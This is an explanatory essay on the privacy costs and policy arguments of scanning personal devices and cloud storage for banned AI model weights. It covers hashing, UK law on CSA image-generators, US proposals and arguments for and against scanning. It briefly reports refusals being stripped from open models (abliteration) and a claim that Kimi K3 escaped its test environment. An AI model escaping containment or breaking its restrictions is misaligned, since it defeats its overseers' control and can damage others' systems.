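# Privacy costs of scanning devices and cloud storage for prohibited AI model weights

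## What model weights are and where possessing them is already a crime

Scanning for prohibited model weights means searching personal computers and cloud storage accounts for copies of artificial intelligence (AI) models that a law forbids people to possess or share. Model weights are the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned, stored in one or more files. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who downloads one can copy it to another disk in minutes, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

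A government that wants to prohibit such a model can act against whoever publishes or hosts it, but copies already on private disks will remain until somebody finds them. Finding them would mean examining the storage of a great many people who hold nothing prohibited. Supporters and opponents of scanning disagree about how much it would harm those people and about its marginal risk reduction, meaning the danger it would remove beyond what other measures would.

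### Weights as files

A language model or an image generator is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The program turns its input, such as a question or a description of a picture, into numbers. It multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, often through dozens of layers, until it produces an answer or an image. The stored numbers are the weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. The program that does the arithmetic is short and freely available, so the differences between models lie almost entirely in their weights. A person who opens a weights file sees only numbers and cannot tell what the model is for by reading them.

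The size of the file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly publish models at two bytes per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes. Home users often shrink a model by rounding each weight to fewer digits, which is called quantisation. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes but loses some quality. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight and 500 gigabytes at half a byte.

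Developers usually split a large model into numbered parts of a few gigabytes each. A small index file records which part holds which layer, and other small files hold the settings and vocabulary. Hobbyists often repack these into a single file for home use. Repacking and rounding change the bytes on the disk a great deal but have little effect on the model's behaviour, which matters for any attempt to recognise a copy.

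A home computer can run a model only if its memory can hold all the weights at once. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is small enough for high-end personal computers, according to *AI for Individual Rights*, the newsletter of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group. The researcher Simon Willison, whom HRF quotes, tested the model and judged that it would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier; it now runs on a capable laptop. The top open-weight models often need extremely expensive hardware. A single data-centre processor has about 80 to 300 gigabytes of memory, so even the shrunken version of a trillion-weight model needs more than one, and most people who want to use such a model rent servers by the hour.

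Storing a model is much easier than running it. An ordinary external drive can hold weights that no home computer could run, and its owner can upload them to a rented server later. A law against possession would therefore apply to people who cannot run the model on their own hardware, and a search limited to powerful machines would miss them.

Some of the relevant files are also small. Image generators tend to be smaller than language models, often a few gigabytes. Users can alter either kind by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. HRF reports that the company Unsloth AI now offers a desktop application for doing this on a personal computer. In a common shortcut, the user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them, which the software saves as a separate file called an adapter instead of a whole new copy of the model.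 Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. The correction can be two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them produces a grid of the full size, but together they hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original layer.

### How a scan recognises a file

The simplest scans rely on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files give the same code, and changing even one bit gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code for any file, from a one-line note to 54 gigabytes of weights. Two people who download the same weights file will get matching codes, but if one of them then rounds the weights, the codes will no longer match.

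A scan compares the files it finds against a hash list, a set of codes that identify forbidden files. The people who run the scan need only the codes, so they do not have to hold the forbidden files. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, now requires pornography sites to use this kind of matching to detect known images of child sexual abuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown as UK Forces Platforms To Hunt Down* (2026).

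Similarity matching compares files by features that survive small changes, so a shrunken or lower-quality copy of a photograph can still match the original. A similar method for weights might compare the broad pattern of the numbers and ignore their last digits. Similarity matching also produces some false positives. A scan may flag a lawful model, or its owner, because the model closely resembles a banned one derived from the same original.

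Scans also differ in where they take place. In provider-side scanning, a cloud company scans files on its own servers, for example by hashing each file as it arrives in a customer's account. In client-side scanning, software on the user's device scans files while they are still readable. For example, a phone could check every file against a hash list before uploading it.

The difference matters because of end-to-end encryption, in which only the users hold the keys, so the company carrying or storing the data cannot read it. If someone encrypts a model on a laptop before uploading it, the cloud company receives what looks like random data, and its hash matches nothing on any list. Some AI services now make a similar promise about conversations. HRF describes two, Tinfoil and Maple, that encrypt a user's prompts and process them inside a sealed hardware environment. If the hardware and the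 encryption are sound, the companies cannot read the prompts.

One proposed way around this is key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of a decryption key, or the means to recover it, for the authorities. For example, a storage company might give half of each customer's key to one agency and half to another, with the agencies agreeing to combine the halves only under a warrant.

### The British offence of possessing an image generator

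The clearest example of a law against possessing model weights is British and covers a narrow class of models. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already a crime in the United Kingdom, but the models that offenders had tuned to produce them were legal. Ministers described this gap in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and cited evidence that such models circulate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces abuse imagery online, had found a web page with links to tuned models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

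Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills the gap for England and Wales. It makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), which is any thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSA images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The definition does not mention model weights, but a file of weights is information in electronic form, and an adapter seems to fit the definition as easily as a complete model.

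The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 of the Act create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland with the same maximum. The Scottish offence covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the other two also cover certain drawings and other non-photographic images.

Whether a model is prohibited depends on what somebody made or adapted it for. A general-purpose image generator is not illegal merely because an offender could misuse it, and ministers say in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The factsheet does not bind courts, which would start from the words "made or adapted for use", but those words support the same reading. A program that calculates hashes cannot determine a model's purpose from its weights, so somebody would first have to obtain each prohibited model, establish what it was for and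 add its hash to a list.

The Act gives a defence to a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another to a person who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was a CSA image-generator. The person charged must prove either defence. A scan that found a listed file would therefore establish a good part of the prosecution's case, and the owner would have to explain how the file got there. Someone who downloads large bundles of models without examining them might have a good explanation, but the police could still seize their computer and interview them.

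Further defences cover the intelligence services, Ofcom, and people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. According to the factsheet, the Act also lets the Secretary of State authorise organisations to hold these models for purposes such as testing. Anyone compiling a hash list of prohibited models would presumably need one of these protections, because they would have to handle the models.

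Under the Act, an internet service provider commits no offence by storing a user's information if it did not know at the time that the information was, or contained, a CSA image-generator, and if it promptly removes the material or disables access to it on finding out. The definition of a provider covers cloud storage companies. Section 72 does not require providers to look for such material, so a provider that never scans stays protected as long as it doesn't know the material is there. If it scans and finds a generator, it must promptly remove it or disable access to keep that protection.

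Going by official records, the offence was most likely not yet in force in early December 2026, though one set of regulations could change that at short notice. Section 255 of the Act leaves the starting date in England and Wales to regulations by the Secretary of State, and the authorities in Northern Ireland and Scotland decide separately. In late August 2026 the official text still marked all three versions of the offence as "prospective". Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force. On 9 November, Powell's *MOJ circular*, a notice for people who work in child protection, passed on the Ministry of Justice's list of newly active offences: sections 104, 105, 107 and 137. Section 72 was not on the list.

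Section 72 criminalises possession of one kind of image model, but the same Act has a separate offence for "nudification tools", software that produces fake intimate images of people, that appears not to cover possession. The government's summary of the Act lists only making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply these tools, so a person who merely keeps one at home appears not to commit the offence. The Home Office issued police guidance on it in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

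### The American proposals

In the United States, the debate has mostly been about models from China and, more recently, models that might become too powerful to control. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, but it has no separate offence of possession. Downloading weights from a Chinese server looks like an import, but it would be much harder to apply that term to a copy that was already on a disk in the United States when the law took effect.

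On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptical observers placed close to the best public models from early that year. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the US government's response. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling a model belonging to the American company Anthropic, that is, by training K3 on that model's outputs. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations.

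None of this would have made it a crime to keep a copy of K3. An Entity List designation restricts what American firms may export to the listed company, but Stout points out that it does not stop an American from downloading a public model. An order against the file under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute for economic sanctions, would conflict with that statute's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout opposes bans on open weights and has reason to stress the obstacles, but the basic point seems sound because these tools control trade, and keeping a file on a private disk is not a transaction. What a ban on open-weight models would look like, and whether anyone could implement it, were still open questions in November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) raised them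 in *Where the Weight Lies*.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026). Unlike a ban on imports, outlawing a kind of system could reach private copies, but those headline provisions do not settle whether a person who only keeps a copy would break the law. An explicit possession offence would also invite free-speech claims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects keeping AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would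 Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts that ruling with British law.

No law or bill in either country appears to order anyone to scan devices or cloud accounts for model weights. The closest British measures, Ofcom's matching rules and a border scan of some travellers' devices, are meant to detect known images.

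## The case for searching storage for dangerous models

Because no law yet orders a search of private storage for model weights, the case for one is an argument about what could justify it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI models could help one person, or a small group, cause harm on a mass scale.
2. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use.
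3. A ban on possession deters few dangerous people if nobody checks what they possess.
4. A search that reports only forbidden files costs people who hold none of them very little.

If all four are true, then above some level of danger a government may search everybody's storage, including that of people it has no reason to suspect.

The case for searching storage combines arguments from different writers. Writers on biological risk argue that some models are dangerous and that nobody can take back their weights once they are released. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that humanity may need intensive surveillance to survive. The British security officials Levy and Robinson argue in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that software can scan private devices safely. None of them proposes scanning storage for model weights,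 and some writers who accept the danger oppose banning open-weight models.

### Models that could help one person do great harm

In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon. It had money and motivation, but its members used the wrong strain of the bacterium and their liquid held too few spores. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 policy framework, cites this failure as evidence that technical knowledge has been the main obstacle for would-be bioterrorists, and argues that AI is removing that obstacle. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols, and in trials at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53.

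Both are closed models from 2025. Open-weight models have probably reached similar general ability by now, since Kimi K3 comes close to the best public models of early 2026. Someone with good answers about protocols would still have considerable work to do before they had a finished weapon, as acknowledged in the framework.

The evidence used to be much thinner. *Propaganda or Science*, an older critique, checked every citation on biological risk in a paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, and found no good evidence among them. Most led back to a single experiment without a control group. The Opus 4 trials partly answer that criticism, because they measured how much the model adds to what people can do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that releasing sufficiently capable weights would cause a high expected number of deaths while defences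 against biological attack remain this weak. That is an argument against publishing the weights, but it doesn't settle what to do about copies already on private disks.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see every request and refuse some. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models potentially carry more risk because it is very difficult to add guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

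Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that users can remove the refusals through a process called abliteration, or download a version from which someone else has already removed them. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked.

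Developers may be able to make future models less dangerous before they publish them. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed texts on biological risk from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then did little better than chance on tests of that knowledge. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material. The filtering increased the amount of computing by less than 1%. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and filtering does not change models that are already public.

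Open-weight models can be monitored to a limited extent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, points out that hosting sites count downloads and some developers ask for contact details before a download. These records can show who obtained a model, but they don't let anyone control what that person does with it. A storage scan would likewise find the file without revealing how it is used.

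### Surveillance as the price of safety

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn useful inventions and some moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, no body reliably settles global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over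 a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would not be enough there, because some people do not care whether they are caught. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide.

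Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would cut the risk from such easily used weapons by only perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the plausible range covers three to six powers of ten, that reduction would matter in between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3 of cases, or 5% to 10%. The same arithmetic would apply to a scan that found half of the dangerous copies.

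Bostrom therefore considers policing that stops nearly every attempt. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world economic output. For the 2019 population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1% of output after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates.

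Scanning storage would be much cheaper and much less intrusive than the freedom tag, but also much weaker. The tag would record what people type and what appears on their screens, so encryption would not hide it, whereas a storage scan could check only the files it could read. Bostrom's case for near-perfect prevention does not automatically apply to a system with such a large gap.

Bostrom offers one reason for stronger surveillance, but he does not claim that the Panopticon would be desirable overall. He leaves other considerations to be weighed against it, including the risk that a despotic government would use the system. That risk arises even if a state builds the system early and leaves it switched off. He would still consider building it early, because a vulnerability might come with only days of warning. For specific dangers, he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely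 watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

MacCarthy argues that a possession ban doesn't need searches of private storage to support it. He compares the claim that only criminals would keep banned models to the argument against gun control, and replies that gun bans have improved public safety anyway. He also argues that a dangerous user would have to get the weights from a hosting site or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. This is persuasive for a model with a trillion weights, which few people can run at home, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop and is already on thousands of disks. MacCarthy is also thinking mostly of ordinary companies and users, whom a ban would deter. People in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would ignore the ban, and a scan could stop them only if it found the file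 before they used it.

### What a search costs people who hold nothing forbidden

A search that reveals only contraband harms no innocent person if the harm of a search is that other people learn things the owner is entitled to keep private, such as a medical letter or a draft novel. A program that reads every file on a disk, reports only those on a hash list and keeps no record of the rest reveals neither the letter nor the novel. If the owner is innocent, people learn only that nothing matched. An owner who has a listed file loses a secret, but had no right to keep it. The usual comparison is with a sniff by a dog that reacts only to drugs, which the US Supreme Court has treated differently from an officer opening a suitcase.

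The reasoning fails if the program flags lawful files, if the list contains things people may legitimately keep, or if someone can quietly change what the program looks for. It also depends on disclosure being the only harm, but someone who objects to being searched without suspicion will object even if the program works perfectly.

Bostrom suggests that a design he calls "structured transparency" might help to meet these conditions. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

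Levy and Robinson make the most detailed case that scanning can meet such conditions in practice. When they wrote, Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Their paper is not government policy, and it concerns child sexual abuse on messaging and social media services that adopt end-to-end encryption. They conclude that engineers could make client-side scanning safe in many settings, though they say it needs more work. They answer three objections:

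- Attackers can make harmless pictures that trigger a match, perhaps to get someone else investigated. Levy and Robinson reply that several independent checks come before any referral to the police.
- Users cannot verify what a scan is looking for, so a government might add other material to the list. Levy and Robinson would have child protection charities in different countries agree on one list, with cryptographic proof that it contains only abuse images and private audits to confirm it.
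- Offenders can disable the scan on their own devices. Levy and Robinson accept that this is a real problem when offenders share images with one another, though they think it possible to make evasion harder. They see no such problem when an offender sends images to a child, because the child has no reason to disable the protection.

In 2021, the American clearing house for reports of suspected child abuse received 29.4 million reports and sent 102,842 of them to Britain's National Crime Agency. Some of these, when checked, were incomplete or did not involve child abuse. The agency referred 20,038 to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. Levy and Robinson could not trace individual reports to convictions, so the figures do not show how many offenders the scans caught.

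Levy and Robinson's answers apply only partly to model weights. Exact hash matching would make it practically impossible to plant a lookalike file, which is an advantage over image matching. But a reviewer can't tell whether a model is innocent by looking at its weights, as a moderator can with a picture, so if a scan used similarity matching, the reviewer might have to run the flagged model to find out what it was. Storage also resembles the situation Levy and Robinson find hardest, in which the person who controls the device is also hiding the file and no potential victim is there to keep the scan running.

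### Where else the controls could go

Writers who accept much of the danger have mostly proposed controls other than searching storage. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls for safety testing before release, restrictions on chip sales and action against large-scale distillation. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail safety tests, enforced at hosting sites and cloud companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also looks for chokepoints. The remedies in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include securing weights against theft, limiting open releases and building models that run only on particular hardware. Developers or governments would have to arrange all of these before the weights spread.

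The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose rules on computing clusters would deliberately exempt most homes. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, the rules would start at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the threshold equals roughly 48 to 160 home computers. Another draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, would have states prohibit the possession of dangerous AI systems, and scanning storage could help enforce that kind of ban.

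*What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs* comes closest to proposing a check on people's own machines. Graphics processors would load a model only if it carried a safety certificate, much as browsers check the certificates of websites. The check would happen when someone tried to run a model, so it would not need to examine stored files or report anything to the authorities. It could block harmless models that hobbyists had fine-tuned, and the writer suggests limiting the check to dangerously powerful ones. Nobody yet knows how to certify reliably that a model is safe.

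For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours starting with the physical steps an attacker would have to take. The argument for scanning must therefore also assume that a search would find the copies dangerous people hold, and that less intrusive measures would not work as well.

| Premise | Disputes that turn on it |
|---|---|
| Some models could help one person cause mass harm | How much danger there is to remove |
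| Nobody can recall or monitor published weights | Whether hosts and cloud companies could control access instead |
| An unchecked ban deters few dangerous people | How much a search would add to a ban |
| A search that reports only forbidden files costs the innocent little | What a scan must read, how many lawful owners it would flag, whether its list would grow, and whether the law allows it |
| A search would find the copies that matter | What encryption hides, and whether key escrow could safely reveal it |
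| No less intrusive measure would do as well | The marginal risk reduction from scanning |

### If the harm is large but not catastrophic

Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Most misuse of open-weight models would fall far below that, and the argument weakens quickly as the harm shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that scanning does each of 300 million people harm equivalent to $10 a year through lost privacy, mistakes and inconvenience, or $3 billion in total. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the scan would have to save an average of 300 lives a year to be worthwhile. It would therefore need to lower the yearly probability of an attack by 0.03 percentage points if the attack would kill a million people, or by 30 percentage points if it would kill a thousand. A 30-point reduction is possible only if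 the yearly risk is already at least 30%.

The scale of the harm also affects which people a scan has to catch. Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models is not practical. If so, a scan would mostly catch careless people. That could help considerably against fraud or abusive images, where many people each do some of the harm and stopping half of them might prevent about half of it. It would help much less if one skilled person could start a pandemic. The possibility of catastrophe is the strongest reason to search, but preventing one would require a search that almost nobody can evade.

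The case for scanning is different for CSA image-generators, which it is an offence to possess in Britain. These models cause severe harm to real victims but don't threaten mass death. They also have almost no lawful use, so an accurate scan would rarely expose anyone with a good reason to keep one. A general language model that could help someone make a pathogen would be far more dangerous, but most of its owners would be using it for ordinary work, and a ban would leave them worse off even before any search began. The case for scanning for image-generators depends much more on the claim that innocent people lose almost nothing. It could fail at a rate of false positives that the public might accept to prevent a pandemic.

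## The cases against searching private storage

Many people who worry about dangerous open-weight models still oppose searching private storage for them. Some want a ban, but would enforce it against the companies that host, run or use models, and let the police search a private disk only with a warrant. Others oppose banning possession, arguing that a government could enforce the ban only with intrusive powers and that the ban would leave a few companies and officials in control of AI.

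### A ban enforced on companies

The US government's voluntary safety review of new AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models. Mark MacCarthy thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he wants them to go through the same review as closed ones. He would outlaw models that fail, because the review has little force if developers can keep distributing them.

MacCarthy responds to an objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, that people around the world can share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. He points to gun bans and to laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep even though criminals ignore them. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would find them about as attractive as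 stolen credit cards, and he considers that result good enough.

Enforcing a ban against hosts and businesses would probably prevent most accidents, and searching home computers would add little. MacCarthy stresses that ordinary use of these models is risky, and mentions that cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. A company's software agent running on a model that tends to break out of its restrictions could damage other people's systems without anyone intending it. But the companies that run many such agents are also the ones most likely to obey a ban.

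His comparisons are less convincing for deliberate misuse. Seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, but seizing a disk leaves every other copy of the model. Copyright is a closer parallel because films are as easy to copy as weights files, and decades of action against hosts have made piracy less convenient without ending it. The comparison with abuse material works against his argument, because governments do not rely only on hosts taking it down. Many investigations begin when a company scans its customers' files and reports a match.

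Joe Khawam's article of September 2026 opens with a case in which the government had very effective control over two AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. One directive was enough because everyone reached the models through Anthropic. A developer that has published its weights cannot cut off access this way, and Khawam argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

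A chokepoint is a place that many users must pass through and few organisations control. MacCarthy's examples are Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A regulator might list a model as prohibited, and the hosting site would then delete it and use hashes to block further uploads. Checking uploads this way is also scanning, but only of files that people have chosen to publish.

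The duty of cloud companies is less clear, because MacCarthy does not say how far it would go. They could refuse to offer a listed model and close the accounts of customers they discovered using it. If the law also made them search customers' private files for the model, the ban would require the kind of search this approach is meant to avoid.

He acknowledges that American law cannot easily reach hosts, developers and customers abroad. He proposes cooperating with China and making access to the American market conditional on meeting American safety rules. Chinese policy could go either way. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Beijing was also apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to Uren (2026),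 in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. If China keeps hosting a model that the United States has banned, Americans who can reach the Chinese site can still download it.

### Copies that are already on private disks

The main objection to a ban enforced on companies is that it does not remove existing private copies. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a 54-gigabyte model takes about 72 minutes to download, and a 2-terabyte model takes about 44 hours. If a foreign developer publishes a model and American officials then need a month to test it, anyone who wants a copy will have time to download one before the ban begins.

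People can also pass a model on without a hosting site. In February 2023 Meta announced its first LLaMA model and offered the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, where users copy from one another and no single host can take the file down. MacCarthy's two chokepoints are therefore not enough for a model that runs on a home computer.

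One reply is that old copies become less useful. An attacker with last year's model has to break into software that developers have since checked with better models. Newer models would be harder to get if the ban on hosts worked. This argument is plausible for hacking, but a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous until someone develops a vaccine or makes the ingredients harder to buy.

For the copies that remain dangerous, this approach relies on warrants. Investigators would show a judge why they suspect a particular person, and the judge could allow them to search that person's devices. They could look for the weights along with messages, purchases and notes, which would reveal much more about the person's plans than the weights would. A possession offence could let the police make an arrest before an attack was ready. However, someone who downloads a model, works alone and buys nothing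 unusual may never give the police grounds for a warrant.

### Searching only suspects

The fullest recent defence of limiting searches to suspects comes from an open letter about child sexual abuse material, not model weights. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They ask the institutions of the European Union to reject proposals for scanning private communications for this material. The Council presidency is next expected to discuss the proposals on 8 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The signatories do not dispute that the material should be illegal, but they want detection to apply only to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, never to a whole service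 or area.

They object partly because they know of no reliable way to detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. Across a whole service, such errors would expose the private information of millions of innocent people. They also object to on-device scanning in itself, because software outside the user's control would inspect messages before encryption or after decryption. They compare it to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes and sending the footage to the police, who would decide whether each dispute was lawful. They expect that governments would extend the system to other material and that people would write less freely.

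These objections apply unevenly to model weights. The warnings about mistakes concern software that matches similar pictures or judges unfamiliar material, not exact hashes. The camera comparison also fits exact matching less well, because exact matching need not send any data unless a file is on the list. However, the computer's owner would still have to accept software that somebody else controls.

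An earlier version of the scientists' letter warned that attackers could frame people with innocent pictures made to match the list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that people can also set off false fire alarms, and that society punishes the culprits and keeps its fire departments. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a false match, unlike a false fire alarm, puts a particular person under suspicion. An attacker who wanted to frame someone with model weights could simply plant a real copy of the banned file, which an exact hash would match.

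A better objection to searching only suspects is that police often need a scan to find them. Many of the suspected child abuse cases that Britain's National Crime Agency referred to local forces in 2021 might never have been discovered if companies had waited for a judge to name someone before scanning.

For a general-purpose model, though, a match would be a much weaker lead. Suppose 100,000 people keep a banned language model and ten of them are planning an attack. A perfect scan would give the police 100,000 names, and only one in 10,000 would belong to an attacker. Investigators would need other evidence to find the ten, and much of it would be the kind that could have supported a warrant without the scan. A match for a CSA image-generator would be a much stronger lead because such a model has almost no lawful use. The scientists' proposal would therefore deprive the police of more leads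 in the British case than under a ban on general-purpose models.

### Leaving possession legal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the ban itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should treat AI like other powerful technologies, not as a superintelligence about to escape control. They think nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful models and include bans on open weights, are infeasible and probably counterproductive.

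They argue that because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, a government that wanted to restrict these models would have to watch more and more people and use increasingly harsh measures. Their 2026 follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one set of dangerous weights leaks, a country that relied on that chokepoint may have little else to protect it.

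Their alternative is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that an attack does less damage even if the attacker has a capable model. Examples might include fixing software faster, keeping backups of hospital records and screening DNA orders, none of which requires knowing what is on a private disk.

The follow-up essay also identifies three features of what it calls extraordinary interventions. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes them in a commentary. Such measures tend to restrict people because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. They also limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of governance. Scanning everyone's storage for a model that has not yet hurt anybody would have the first two features. It would have the third if it were imposed by an emergency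 order, but not if it were required by a law passed after a long public debate.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, is more concerned about who would be left in control. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. The only way to rule out misuse, he argues, would be to stop people from using the full model directly, which would give those who still had access great power over everyone else. Howard would rather make powerful models widely available, so that more people can study the dangers and work on defences.

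Howard was writing about proposals to regulate developers, and searching private disks would take the same logic further. In the episode Khawam describes, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of one government's directive, and customers around the world lost access to them. Someone running an open-weight model at home would not have been affected. A chokepoint is useful to a regulator because of the control it provides, but that control also makes users dependent on the regulator and the company.

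American technology companies made a commercial version of this argument in the summer of 2026. In an open letter organised by Nvidia (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026), they wrote that open weights create competition and keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that run these models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that American restrictions would lead developers elsewhere to build on tools from other countries.

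MacCarthy could answer that he would ban only the models that fail safety tests, leaving plenty of competition among the rest. That works as long as few open models are dangerous. But in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A ban with a fixed threshold would then cover the leading open models. If small models keep improving as fast as they have, it could cover models on ordinary laptops soon afterwards. The ban could broaden without any change in the law, and a scan enforcing it would flag many more people each year.

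Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard all write about general-purpose AI, so their arguments give little reason to oppose the British offence of possessing a CSA image-generator. Keeping those models illegal does not restrict access to general AI, and they have already caused harm.

### If a published model proves catastrophic

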